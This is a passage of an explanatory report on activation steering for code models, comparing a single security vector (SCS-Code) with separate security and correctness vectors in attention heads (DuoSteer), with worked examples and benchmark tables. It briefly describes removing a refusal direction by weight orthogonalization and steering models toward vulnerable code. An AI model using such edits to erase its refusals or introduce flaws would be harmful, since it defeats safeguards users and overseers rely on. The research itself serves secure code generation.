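# Whether one activation-steering intervention can serve both safety and correctness in code models

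## What secure code, correct code and activation steering mean

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. As a model runs, it turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Steering adds another list of numbers, the steering vector, to some of those activations, which shifts the output. Researchers first used the technique to adjust tone and attitude, such as positive sentiment or flattery, and have since tried it on models that write code.

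Code may fail to do what the task asks, and it may separately contain a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch et al., 2026) proposes SCS-Code, which adds a single vector for security. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) proposes DuoSteer, which adds one vector for security and another for correctness, each in its own part of the model. The two designs reflect a disagreement about whether one intervention can make code both secure and correct, or whether the two aims need separate edits.

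### Two meanings of "safety"

Researchers use the word "safety" for two unrelated things. Yan and Yao call code safe when it has no vulnerabilities. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) use "safety" to describe whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. Their "safety score" comes from a second model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, which classifies each answer as harmful or not.

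In this report, code security means the absence of exploitable flaws in generated code, and refusal means declining harmful requests. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. It might refuse to write malware but produce an exploitable login page, or build a phishing site on request with sound input checks. Most of the evidence on steering code models concerns code security. Refusal matters mainly because a steering vector meant for another behaviour may disturb it.

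### One task, four outcomes

Security engineers sort flaws by type with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list that its community maintains and MITRE publishes. MITRE's *CWE-502* covers "Deserialization of Untrusted Data". To deserialize is to turn stored bytes back into objects that a program can use. Python's built-in `pickle` module does this, but loading the bytes can run any code hidden in them. OpenSSF's *CWE-502*, a page in a secure-coding guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, includes an example in which loading the data launches another program. The page recommends using `pickle` only where no text-based format will work.

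Suppose, then, that a model gets the following task. Write a function `save` that packs a user's display settings for storage in the browser, and a function `load` that unpacks them again. The test is that `{"theme": "dark"}` should come back unchanged. The browser belongs to the user, so an attacker may have written the data that reaches `load`. Here are four things the model might write for `load`, with a `save` to match:

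| Body of `load` | Returns the settings? | Exploitable? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return json.loads(data)` | yes | no | secure and correct |
| `pass  # parse the data safely here` | no | no | secure but useless |
| `return pickle.loads(data)` | yes | yes | correct but vulnerable |
| `return list(pickle.loads(data))` | no | yes | neither |

(The last version returns only the names of the settings and loses their values.)

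Models do write code like the useless version. When Wendlinger and colleagues placed a comment about security before the code that a model had to complete, models often responded with only more comments. With StarCoder2, an open code model, adding the security comment reduced the share of outputs that passed their functional tests from 73.0% to 19.6%, while the measured security rate rose from 61.3% to 81.7%.

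That rise is possible because researchers usually check security with a static analyser, which examines source code without running it and looks for known dangerous patterns. GitHub's analyser, CodeQL, covers the `pickle` case with a rule called *Deserialization of user-controlled data*. The rule's example is a `pickle.loads` call on data straight from a web request, and the recommended fix is `json.loads`. An empty function contains no dangerous call, so it passes. An analyser can also miss flaws for which it has no rule, and nobody knows how many it misses in these experiments.

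### Residual stream, layers and heads

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token. This vector, which each layer updates in turn, is called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model used in both the SCS-Code and DuoSteer experiments, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

Each layer adds something to the stream and leaves the rest in place. The additions come from two sources. Attention heads, of which this model has 32 per layer and so 1,024 in all, bring in information from earlier tokens. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector by itself. Writing $x$ for the vector as it enters a layer and $h$ for the heads of that layer, Wendlinger and colleagues put it as follows:

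$$x' = x + \sum_{h} h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Since layers work by adding to the residual stream, a researcher can add a vector too. SCS-Code adds its vector to the whole stream at one layer, and all later layers receive the change. DuoSteer adds shorter vectors, 128 numbers each in Llama-3.1-8B, to the outputs of selected heads before those outputs join the stream. This is much more targeted, but it requires knowing which heads to pick.

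### How a steering vector is made and added

The usual recipe is difference-in-means. Run the model on examples that have some property and average the activations at a chosen place; do the same for examples that lack it; subtract. For code security:

$$v = \text{mean}(x_{\text{secure}}) - \text{mean}(x_{\text{vulnerable}})$$

Then, while the model writes new code, add a multiple of the result at the same place:

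$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

The number α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way, towards vulnerable code.

Suppose each activation has two numbers instead of 4,096. Two secure examples produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2), and two vulnerable ones produce (1, 2) and (1, 4), with mean (1, 3). The steering vector is (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). If the model's activation is (2, 2) partway through a new program, steering with α = 1 moves it to (5, 1), and α = −1 moves it to (−1, 3). Steering with α = 3 moves it to (11, −1), which is far from all four examples, so there is no particular reason to expect the model to produce sensible text.

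Suppose that later layers use the second number to keep track of what the task requires. The security vector also lowers that number, from 2 to 1 at α = 1, because the secure examples happened to have a lower average value. The worry about using a single vector is that it could make code less correct in this way while making it more secure. If the secure examples had instead had a higher average value for the second number, the same vector would have helped with both aims.

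The choice of examples for the subtraction matters because any property that differs between the two sets ends up in the vector, wanted or not. Isolating security would require comparing secure, correct code with vulnerable, correct code. For their correctness vector, Yan and Yao compare secure, correct code with secure, incorrect code, which keeps security the same on both sides. A joint vector is built by comparing secure, correct code with vulnerable, incorrect code, which combines both differences into one direction with one strength.

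Values of α are not directly comparable between studies. Wendlinger and colleagues add the plain difference, while Yan and Yao first divide each component by its standard deviation, which measures how much that component normally varies. An α of 3 in Yan and Yao's experiments therefore changes the activations by a different amount than an α of 3 in Wendlinger and colleagues' experiments.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made vectors from single pairs of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate". Later that year, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), averaged over many pairs of answers and found that large multipliers made the text worse. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models, which made it seem plausible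 that one direction might also control other complex behaviours. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering along them leads to much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.

### Reading a property and testing a cause

Activations can contain information that has no influence on what the model writes, so detecting information and testing its influence require different experiments. The disagreement over whether safety and correctness need one steering vector or two depends partly on this distinction.

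A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects information in a model's activations. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "secure" or "vulnerable" from the total. Yan and Yao train a separate probe for every layer and every head, and hold back a fifth of the data to check its accuracy. High accuracy means that the distinction can be decoded from the activations, but it doesn't show that later layers use it. For example, a head might respond to the word `pickle` earlier in the text, which is a strong clue to a vulnerability, without having influenced the model's choice of `pickle` when it wrote the import line.

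Yan and Yao test a head's causal effect with a head knockout, which sets that head's output to zero throughout the response. They then feed the model two finished programs for the same task, one secure and one vulnerable, and record the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to each. In an invented example, the intact model assigns −0.50 to the secure program and −0.60 to the vulnerable one, a margin of 0.10 in favour of security. With the head's output set to zero, the values become −0.58 and −0.57, and the margin falls to −0.01. The head's causal effect is the change in the margin, −0.11, where the minus sign means that the head favoured secure code.

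This test is causal, but it has limits. It measures the model's preference between two given texts, which is not quite the same as what it would write unaided. Because it removes one head at a time, it can miss heads that compensate for each other. And if the head never outputs zero in normal use, part of the effect could come from giving later layers unusual input. Activation patching addresses this last problem by replacing the head's output with one recorded in a contrasting run, such as a run on the vulnerable program instead of the secure one. Yan and Yao mention it as a possible refinement of their ranking of heads.

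A more drastic test removes a direction from the model for good. In weight orthogonalization, Arditi and colleagues take every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream and subtract the part that lies along a chosen direction $\hat{r}$ (a vector of length one):

$$W \leftarrow W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W$$

No layer can then write anything along that direction. The same operation removes the direction (3, −1) from the activation (2, 2) in the example above and leaves (0.8, 2.4), which has no component along (3, −1).

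Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this to Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. Their direction came from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many simpler components. They chose the component that was active more often for problems the model went on to solve than for those it got wrong. Removing it ruined 83.6% of the solutions that had been correct, compared with 19.0% for a control component unrelated to correctness, so much of the damage seems specific to the chosen direction. However, the edited model mostly produced comments or empty strings, which would be expected if the direction were necessary for writing any code at all. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the direction separates correct programs from incorrect ones.

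Steering is a causal test of whether adding a direction to a model's activations is enough to change its output. It needs a control, ideally an unrelated vector of the same magnitude.

### The measures

For functional correctness the standard measure is pass@k, with the estimator that *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) set out. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, small checks that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. If the model writes $n$ programs for a task and $c$ of them pass, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

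$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all tasks. For $k = 1$ this is just $c/n$, the share of programs that work.

Secure-pass@1 is the share of programs that pass both the unit tests and the security checks. Wendlinger and colleagues take its definition from *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024), which introduced CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 coding prompts covering 34 CWEs. If a model writes ten programs for a task, six of them work, and four of those six are also secure, then pass@1 is 0.6 and secure-pass@1 is 0.4. Secure@1-pass considers only the working programs, so it is 4/6, or about 0.67. The SVEN security rate, named after an earlier method for training models to write secure code, is the share of programs that are secure after removing duplicates and programs that do not compile. It does not measure whether the programs do anything,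 and it is the rate that rose when StarCoder2 filled its answers with comments.

Yan and Yao score safety and correctness separately. Their vulnerability rate V is the share of outputs in which CodeQL finds the type of flaw under test, and they caution that it covers only detectable vulnerabilities. Their correctness rate C is the share of outputs that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model acting as judge, rates as doing what the task requires. They instruct the judge to ignore security problems and list `pickle` as an example, so the correct-but-vulnerable `load` function raises both C and V. They combine the two rates in a joint score, C(1−V). A model that writes only comments has a V of zero, but its joint score is also zero because its C is zero.

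C(1−V) equals the share of outputs that are both correct and secure only if the two properties are statistically independent. If 60 of 100 programs are correct and 40 are vulnerable, the joint score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The actual share could be anywhere from 0.20, if all 40 vulnerable programs are correct, to 0.60, if none of them is. Secure-pass@1 measures this share directly, because it checks each program against both requirements. A model that scores 0.36 on C(1−V) may therefore produce much more or much less code that is both correct and secure than one that scores 0.36 on secure-pass@1.

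## The case for a single security vector

Wendlinger and colleagues, at the German security institute Fraunhofer AISEC, published SCS-Code in March 2026. They argue that a model's activations often distinguish secure from vulnerable code even while the model is writing the vulnerable kind. If that is right, further security training may be unnecessary. Strengthening the existing signal should be enough, and adding a vector to the activations does this with almost no extra compute.

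### The signal inside the model

The first evidence comes from pairs of code snippets that differ only in security. At layer 15, the activations for secure and insecure snippets separate along one direction, much more clearly than in early and late layers. Wendlinger and colleagues found the same pattern for C++ in StarCoder2 and for Java in DeepSeek-Coder.

Wendlinger and colleagues also looked at individual tokens. One example has two versions of a password-hashing function, one of which uses the outdated MD5 algorithm. The three tokens that align best with the security vector are all in the secure version, and the three that align worst are all in the MD5 version. The researchers conclude that code models are often "aware" of vulnerabilities as they write them.

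The measurements support a narrower claim, because a model with two finished snippets in its prompt has an easier task than one that has to avoid the flaw in new code. Also, the activation at the token `md5` exists only once that token is in the text, which may be too late to prevent the flaw.

Other studies do find information about security that models fail to use. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) also tested finished code, asking Qwen2.5-Coder models whether a snippet contained a particular vulnerability. The 7B model was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, but a linear probe on its activations was right 79% of the time. The 14B model was right 40% of the time, and its probe 82%.

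A harder test is to predict the flaw before the model writes any code. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, made small random edits to coding prompts and recorded which edits changed the outcome. They then trained probes on the activation at the prompt's last token to predict whether the code would be both functional and secure. The probes had an AUC of about 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did better on flaws fixed by adding a check on untrusted input (0.753) than on flaws fixed by choosing one safer setting, such as a stronger algorithm (0.674). Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that models determine a function's overall structure early but make small choices only at the relevant token.

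So the advance signal is modest, and it is weaker for flaws like the MD5 one. This matters less for steering than for prediction, because a vector added at every token is still present when the model picks the algorithm. The same experiments suggest that small changes can tip some of these choices. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the prompt made DeepSeek-Coder drop a check that had stopped an archive from writing files outside its folder. A small change to the activations might plausibly make the model include such a check.

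None of this guarantees that steering will work. Yan and Yao could distinguish secure from vulnerable code with 71–87% accuracy using the best layer for each flaw type. But among individual attention heads, they found almost no relation between how well the flaw can be detected from a head and how much that head affects the model's preference. Only experiments on newly written code can show whether steering works.

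### Building the vector

Wendlinger and colleagues started from a public collection of synthetic code pairs, with over 400 pairs per programming language. Each prompt shows the model a secure and an insecure snippet, labelled (A) and (B), and asks which it chooses. In one example, both snippets run the `ls` command on text that a user types. The secure one passes the text as a separate argument, while the insecure one pastes it into a shell command, where an attacker could add a second command.

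The method appends "(A)" to the prompt and records the activation at that answer, then does the same with "(B)". The steering vector is the average, across prompts, of the secure answer's activation minus the insecure answer's. Because the two runs are identical up to the answer, there is no need to decide where in a long program to measure.

If the secure snippet were always (A), however, the vector would mostly encode the difference between the two letters. Shuffling the order fixes this. Suppose each difference consists of a security part $s$ and a letter part, which is $+d$ when the secure snippet is (A) and $-d$ when it is (B). With $n_A$ pairs of the first kind and $n_B$ of the second, the average is

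$$v = s + \frac{n_A - n_B}{n_A + n_B}\, d$$

An even split removes the letter part completely. A split of 27 to 23 leaves 8% of it.

A vector built from about 50 pairs was already about 99% aligned with the one from the full collection, so more pairs of the same sort add little. A different collection, however, can give a different vector. Wendlinger and colleagues built Python security vectors from three datasets and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. At layer 15, the similarities were 0.92 to 0.95 in StarCoder2 but only 0.58 to 0.75 in Llama 3.1. The team calls the choice of dataset negligible, which seems too strong for Llama because a similarity of 0.58 is an angle of about 55 degrees.

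The layer was chosen by adding the vector at each layer in turn, repeating the multiple-choice questions and counting how many answers flipped. The effect was largest at layers 12 and 13 in most models and at layer 15 in StarCoder2. Models were easier to push towards the insecure answer than towards the secure one.

When the model writes code, SCS-Code adds the vector at the chosen layer with α = 1. It does this at every token, including prompt tokens, so the attention heads in later layers also receive altered activations for the prompt. SCS-Code uses the Python vector for all programming languages.

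### One direction for many kinds of flaw

One vector may not cover every vulnerability. Replacing MD5 has little in common with checking a file path, and Wendlinger and colleagues found that activations cluster by type of flaw. A simple classifier separated four types best at layer 14, close to the layer where they add the general vector.

The most detailed evidence that one direction can work for different flaws comes from cryptography. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) built 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages, covering ten kinds of misuse. The programs in each pair differ only in one cryptographic choice, such as using SHA-256 instead of SHA-1, or a random key instead of a fixed one. Subtracting the flawed program's activations from the secure program's gives a "repair vector" for each pair.

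Repairs of the same kind pointed in similar directions across languages (average cosine similarities of 0.61 to 0.69), while repairs of different kinds in the same language were nearly perpendicular (0.10 to 0.13). Even so, Lu and colleagues found one axis per model along which 89–98% of repairs in held-out programs pointed the same way. Adding that direction during generation raised the rate of secure choices by 5.3 to 15.0 percentage points across five models.

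Nearly perpendicular vectors can share an axis because each of them contributes to their average. If $n$ vectors of equal length all have cosine similarity $\rho$ with one another, each has a similarity with the average of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

For ten vectors and ρ = 0.12, this is 0.46, compared with 0.32 if the vectors were exactly perpendicular. The shared direction might therefore be a combination of ten separate repairs rather than a general notion of security. However, Lu and colleagues report that a shared direction also helps with a kind of misuse they left out when building it, which a combination of separate repairs would not explain. That improvement is in security, so it does not show whether the code still works correctly.

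### Results on CodeGuard+

The main test of SCS-Code used the CodeGuard+ benchmark. The benchmark's prompts come from two older collections, and *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* describes how they were reworded to suit unit tests. Wendlinger and colleagues ran six models ten times each and counted a program as insecure if either of two static analysers, CodeQL and SonarQube, flagged it. The table gives percentages without steering and with steering at α = 1. Secure@1-pass is calculated over only the working programs, while secure-pass@1 is calculated over all programs.

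| Model | Type | pass@1 | secure@1-pass | secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | general | 52.9 → 53.1 | 45.8 → 50.1 | 33.0 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | general | 75.9 → 78.8 | 61.5 → 61.9 | 49.7 → 52.9 |
| Mistral | general | 73.2 → 76.5 | 57.3 → 60.8 | 44.2 → 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | code | 80.3 → 84.4 | 60.0 → 65.0 | 52.8 → 60.3 |
| CodeLlama | code | 68.1 → 65.7 | 57.4 → 62.8 | 42.1 → 48.2 |
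| StarCoder2 | code | 73.0 → 72.9 | 56.3 → 61.0 | 45.5 → 46.4 |

Steering improves both pass@1 and secure-pass@1 for Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek-Coder, and the 95% confidence intervals with and without steering don't overlap. These three models are the best evidence that one vector can serve both safety and correctness. With steering, CodeLlama writes more code that is both working and secure, but less working code overall. Llama 2 gains a little on secure-pass@1 and nothing on pass@1. StarCoder2's changes on both measures are within the margin of error.

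The models improve in different ways. In Llama 3.1, the share of working programs that are secure barely changes, so much of its gain on secure-pass@1 comes from more programs working. In CodeLlama, fewer programs work, so the whole gain comes from a larger share of them being secure. The same method thus seems to produce something closer to a correctness vector in Llama 3.1 and a security vector in CodeLlama.

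Reversing the vector provides further evidence in two models that it acts as a security direction. With α = −1, secure-pass@1 falls from 44.2% to 37.1% in Mistral and from 52.8% to 47.3% in DeepSeek-Coder, while pass@1 barely changes in either. In Llama 3.1, however, secure-pass@1 is 50.6% with the reversed vector, which is no worse than without steering.

Llama 3.1 is also the only model for which Wendlinger and colleagues report a random-vector control. They added five random vectors of the same length as the security vector. Pass@1 was 75.6% and secure-pass@1 was 49.0%, both close to the unsteered rates, so a disturbance of that size does not help by itself. The control does not show whether the improvement has anything to do with security. Llama's gain is largely in working code, so a vector for general code quality might have done just as well and would have been a more informative comparison.

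### Results on CWEval

CWEval has more than 100 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task comes with one test for function and another for a specific vulnerability, and both tests run the code. An empty function therefore gets no credit, and the result doesn't depend on a static analyser's rules. Wendlinger and colleagues tried four models on it:

| Model | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
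| Llama 3.1 | 33.3 → 37.2 | 13.6 → 16.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 42.2 → 41.2 | 16.8 → 20.1 |
| CodeLlama | 40.5 → 38.9 | 19.0 → 20.1 |
| Mistral | 40.4 → 39.9 | 17.0 → 18.9 |

Secure-pass@1 rises in all four models, although CodeLlama's rise is within the margin of error. Only Llama 3.1 also writes more working code. DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral, which had gained three or four points of pass@1 on CodeGuard+, show no gain here, and CodeLlama's pass@1 falls again.

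Llama's result is more convincing here than on CodeGuard+. The share of its working programs that are secure (secure-pass@1 divided by pass@1) rose from about 41% to 45%, so on this benchmark the vector improved both security and correctness in the same model. Still, only about one in six steered programs is both working and secure.

### Comparison with other methods

SCS-Code most clearly beats SafeCoder, which fine-tunes a model on secure code. With CodeLlama on CodeGuard+, SafeCoder has the higher SVEN security rate (79.8% against 72.0%), but only 35.0% of its programs work, compared with 65.7% for SCS-Code. Secure-pass@1 is 25.5% for SafeCoder and 48.2% for SCS-Code. On CWEval, SafeCoder reduces CodeLlama's pass@1 from 40.5% to 8.8%.

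With Mistral the two methods are level on CodeGuard+, at 49.0% for SafeCoder and 48.7% for SCS-Code on secure-pass@1, although steering produces more working code. (The steered figure comes from the main experiment, because the comparison table repeats CodeLlama's unsteered results in Mistral's row.)

Constrained decoding, which makes the model's output satisfy token-based rules, is a stronger alternative to steering. On CodeGuard+, it beats steering on secure-pass@1 by 59.2% to 52.9% with Llama 3.1 and 62.4% to 60.3% with DeepSeek-Coder. Wendlinger and colleagues object that such rules won't carry over to new tasks. The CWEval results are somewhat consistent with that objection, since SCS-Code leads by about one point with both models, but these leads are within the margin of error.

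Combining the two methods also helps in some cases. With Llama 3.1 on CodeGuard+, using both raises pass@1 to 85.9% and secure-pass@1 to 61.6%, higher than with either method alone. But with DeepSeek-Coder on CWEval, the combination does slightly worse than steering alone.

A comment asking for secure code hurts performance even in Llama 3.1, which doesn't collapse the way StarCoder2 does. On CodeGuard+, the comment lowers pass@1 from 75.9% to 66.6% and secure-pass@1 from 49.7% to 46.2%, while steering raises both scores.

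### Whether code models pay a price

Wendlinger and colleagues suggest, based on the CodeGuard+ results, that general-purpose models such as Llama 3.1 can improve in both security and correctness, while code models typically lose some correctness as they become more secure. They tentatively attribute this to training on code, which may have already fixed some of the problems that steering would fix.

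The results don't support this division very well. DeepSeek-Coder is a code model, and it has the largest gains of all six models on CodeGuard+ in both pass@1 and secure-pass@1. Llama 2, a general model, gains nothing on pass@1. DeepSeek-Coder drops by a point on CWEval, but so does the score of Mistral, a general model, and both changes are within the margin of error. Only CodeLlama clearly loses correctness on both benchmarks. Wendlinger and colleagues also find that the directions for security and correctness are better aligned in code models, so one would expect the opposite pattern.

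Yu and colleagues found further counterexamples when they steered three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with difference-in-means vectors. Security and correctness on HumanEval, a set of general programming problems, improved in all three. In the 7B model, the security rate rose from 76.8% to 84.0% and HumanEval pass@1 from 79.9% to 81.4%. They suggest one reason may be that buggy code is also more likely to be vulnerable, so steering away from one kind of code partly steers away from the other.

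Unlike SCS-Code, however, their method has a separate vector for each type of vulnerability and adds a vector only when a probe detects that type of flaw in the current activations. When Yu and colleagues removed this condition in the 7B model, using vectors derived from the probes, security still improved to 81.7%, but HumanEval pass@1 fell to 77.0%, below the unsteered model. With the condition in place, the same vectors gave 84.3% security and 82.0% pass@1. SCS-Code's vector is always on, so it may also lower correctness, although a single vector probably disturbs the model less than corrections for nine types of flaw at once.

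## The case for two vectors in different attention heads

CodeLlama wrote more secure code under SCS-Code, but less of it worked. Yan and Yao, at George Mason University, found a much larger loss of correctness in Llama-3.1-8B when they added a security vector to the attention heads that most affect security. For path traversal, one type of flaw, the share of vulnerable outputs fell by 5.8 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs fell by 18.6 points. They attribute this loss to the vector also disturbing nearby parts of the model that govern correctness. They therefore gave DuoSteer, which they published in August 2026, a separate vector for correctness.

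### Pairs from the model's own code

SCS-Code's vector comes from ready-made code pairs and from the activation at a single answer letter. Yan and Yao instead had Llama write the code, and they averaged each head's output over every token of the program. They took tasks from four public collections and sampled ten answers to each, then ten more with a prompt that asked for a specific vulnerability, "naturally integrated and not explicitly mentioned". They labelled the answers with CodeQL and matched secure ones with vulnerable ones to make 9,342 pairs of Python programs, which they call CodeSec-Pairs.

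| Flaw | What goes wrong | Within-prompt pairs | Cross-prompt pairs | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-022) | a user's file name reaches outside the intended folder | 1,344 | 1,813 | 70 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-079) | a web page runs a visitor's text as script | 1,723 | 2,229 | 51 |
| Code injection (CWE-094) | the program runs user input as code | 400 | 467 | 51 |
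| Improper certificate validation (CWE-295) | the program skips the check of a server's identity | 393 | 251 | 51 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | loading untrusted data runs code hidden in it | 400 | 322 | 51 |

Yan and Yao make their security vectors only from within-prompt pairs, in which both programs answer the same ordinary prompt. If the vulnerable program had come from a prompt that asks for a flaw, the vector would partly encode that request.

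Ordinary prompts gave too few vulnerable programs for some flaws, so the head knockouts also use cross-prompt pairs, which match a secure answer to the ordinary prompt with a vulnerable answer to a prompt that requests the flaw. During a knockout, the model reads both programs after the ordinary prompt, so the request for a flaw is never in its context. For each flaw, Yan and Yao knock out only the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, a quarter of the model's heads, and rank them by causal effect.

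### The correctness vector

The second vector is computed only from secure programs, so that one vector's strength controls security and the other's controls correctness. But too few of the programs that CodeQL had passed were also functionally correct to give a stable average. The researchers therefore ran Llama with the security vector switched on, collected more outputs that CodeQL passed, and paired the correct ones with the incorrect ones, which gave about 400 pairs for each flaw.

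Some of the incorrect programs in those pairs probably failed because of the security steering. If so, the correctness vector partly encodes how to undo the security vector's damage. That would help DuoSteer, but it would make the vector a poorer guide to correctness in general.

The full intervention applies to one head at a time:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha_s \frac{v_{\text{sec}}}{\sigma}\,[\text{head} \in H_{\text{sec}}] + \alpha_c \frac{v_{\text{cor}}}{\sigma}\,[\text{head} \in H_{\text{cor}}]$$

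Here $z$ is the head's output at the current token, and $v_{\text{sec}}$ and $v_{\text{cor}}$ are that head's security and correctness vectors. The standard deviation σ has one value for each number in $z$. $H_{\text{sec}}$ contains the top-ranked heads for security, typically 32 or 64, and $H_{\text{cor}}$ contains the top-ranked heads for correctness. Each square bracket equals 1 if the head is in the set and 0 if it isn't. The "two vectors" are therefore two sets of short vectors, each set with its own strength.

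Take an invented head whose output has two numbers instead of 128:

- The output is $z$ = (0.5, 1.0), and σ = (0.4, 0.5).
- The security vector is (0.2, −0.1), which becomes (0.5, −0.2) after division by σ.
- The correctness vector is (0.04, 0.15), which becomes (0.1, 0.3).

With $\alpha_s$ = 3 and $\alpha_c$ = 5, the strengths that worked best for unsafe deserialization, a head in only the security set moves to (2.0, 0.4), and a head in only the correctness set moves to (1.0, 2.5). A head in both sets receives both vectors and moves to (2.5, 1.9), so the correctness vector more than offsets the drop in the second number caused by the security vector. The number of heads in both sets ranges from 2 of 32 for certificate validation to 25 of 64 for deserialization.

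Yan and Yao describe α as roughly the number of standard deviations by which the activation moves, but the equation doesn't quite match that description. In the example, the security vector moves the first number by 1.5, which is 3.75 standard deviations, and the second by 0.6, which is 1.2 standard deviations.

The idea of keeping vectors apart is older than DuoSteer, although the paper describes its way of combining them as new. Two years earlier, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, made vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2. Merging them into one vector mostly failed. When they added each vector at its own layer, the effects on short-sightedness and wealth-seeking were about as strong as with one vector at a time, but those on two other behaviours became weaker and erratic. The fifth behaviour, sycophancy,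 hardly responded even when steered alone. DuoSteer adds a causal test for choosing where each vector goes.

Applying two vectors in different places doesn't guarantee that both will keep their full effect. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered the same Llama model and a general-purpose Qwen model towards up to four writing preferences at once, such as a formal tone with rhetorical questions. They compared four ways of combining the vectors, one of which put each vector at a different layer. With all four, the individual traits became weaker as the number of vectors grew. They studied writing style, which is very different from working code, and changed the whole residual stream rather than selected heads. Still, Yan and Yao could easily have got a weaker version of each effect by using two vectors.

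### Results on Llama

The test questions come from SecCodePLT, a benchmark of security-sensitive coding tasks. Llama answers each of the 51 questions once, so a single answer changes a rate by about two percentage points. The table gives percentages for the unsteered model, then for the security vector alone at its causal heads (which Yan and Yao call CausalMD), then for DuoSteer.

| Flaw | Vulnerability rate V | Correctness rate C | Joint score C(1−V) |
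|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 → 27.1 → 30.0 | 72.9 → 54.3 → 61.4 | 48.9 → 39.6 → 43.0 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 → 17.6 → 3.9 | 90.2 → 78.4 → 82.3 | 40.7 → 64.6 → 79.1 |
| Code injection | 51.0 → 33.3 → 37.2 | 25.5 → 9.8 → 27.5 | 12.5 → 6.5 → 17.2 |
| Certificate validation | 5.9 → 7.8 → 7.8 | 41.2 → 60.8 → 60.8 | 38.8 → 56.0 → 56.0 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 → 19.6 → 0.0 | 58.8 → 54.9 → 94.1 | 20.8 → 44.1 → 94.1 |

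Yan and Yao chose the number of heads and the strengths that gave the best joint score on these same questions. The figures therefore show the best each method can do, which is probably better than a user would get.

The security vector alone lowers both V and C for four of the five flaws. For path traversal and code injection, C falls so far that the joint score ends up below the unsteered model's. For certificate validation, the fifth flaw, the vector raises C by almost 20 points and barely changes security, with one more vulnerable program out of 51. So a security vector at causal heads doesn't always damage correctness, even in the model where Yan and Yao found the problem.

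DuoSteer's best result is for unsafe deserialization, where V falls to zero and C rises from 58.8% to 94.1%. Results for cross-site scripting also improve greatly, although C stays below its unsteered level of 90.2%. DuoSteer fails on path traversal. The second vector recovers some of the lost correctness but loses half of the small security gain, and the joint score is still 5.9 points below the unsteered model's. Yan and Yao attribute this to the security vector, which has little causal influence on path traversal.

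Averaged over the five flaws, DuoSteer lowers V by 26.1 points (Yan and Yao's abstract gives 26.9) and raises C by 7.5. The security vector alone lowers V by 20.8 and C by 6.1. Deserialization strongly affects these averages. Without it, DuoSteer raises C by only about half a point.

For every flaw except code injection, DuoSteer's best setting is the CausalMD setting with the correctness vector added, so the difference between their results is that vector's effect. For deserialization, the vector raises correctness by 39.2 points and removes all the remaining vulnerabilities. For cross-site scripting, it lowers the vulnerability rate by another 13.7 points and raises correctness by 3.9. For certificate validation, it changes neither rate.

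So the correctness vector sometimes improves security considerably. This may be because the correct programs used to derive it are all secure too, so steering towards them might favour a working call to `json.loads` over both a broken program and a call to `pickle.loads`. This makes DuoSteer more useful, but it also means that the two vectors don't control independent properties.

The code injection result is harder to interpret because DuoSteer's best setting for that flaw lowers the security strength from 5 to 2 and uses more heads. Part of the recovery in C, from 9.8% to 27.5%, could come from the weaker security steering. Yan and Yao also tried a joint vector, which did worse than DuoSteer on all five flaws.

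### Results on Qwen

Yan and Yao repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using 500 new pairs of secure and vulnerable code for each flaw and 300 more pairs for each correctness vector. The columns are in the same order as for Llama.

| Flaw | Vulnerability rate V | Correctness rate C | Joint score C(1−V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 28.6 → 25.7 → 25.7 | 72.9 → 71.4 → 78.6 | 52.0 → 53.1 → 58.4 |
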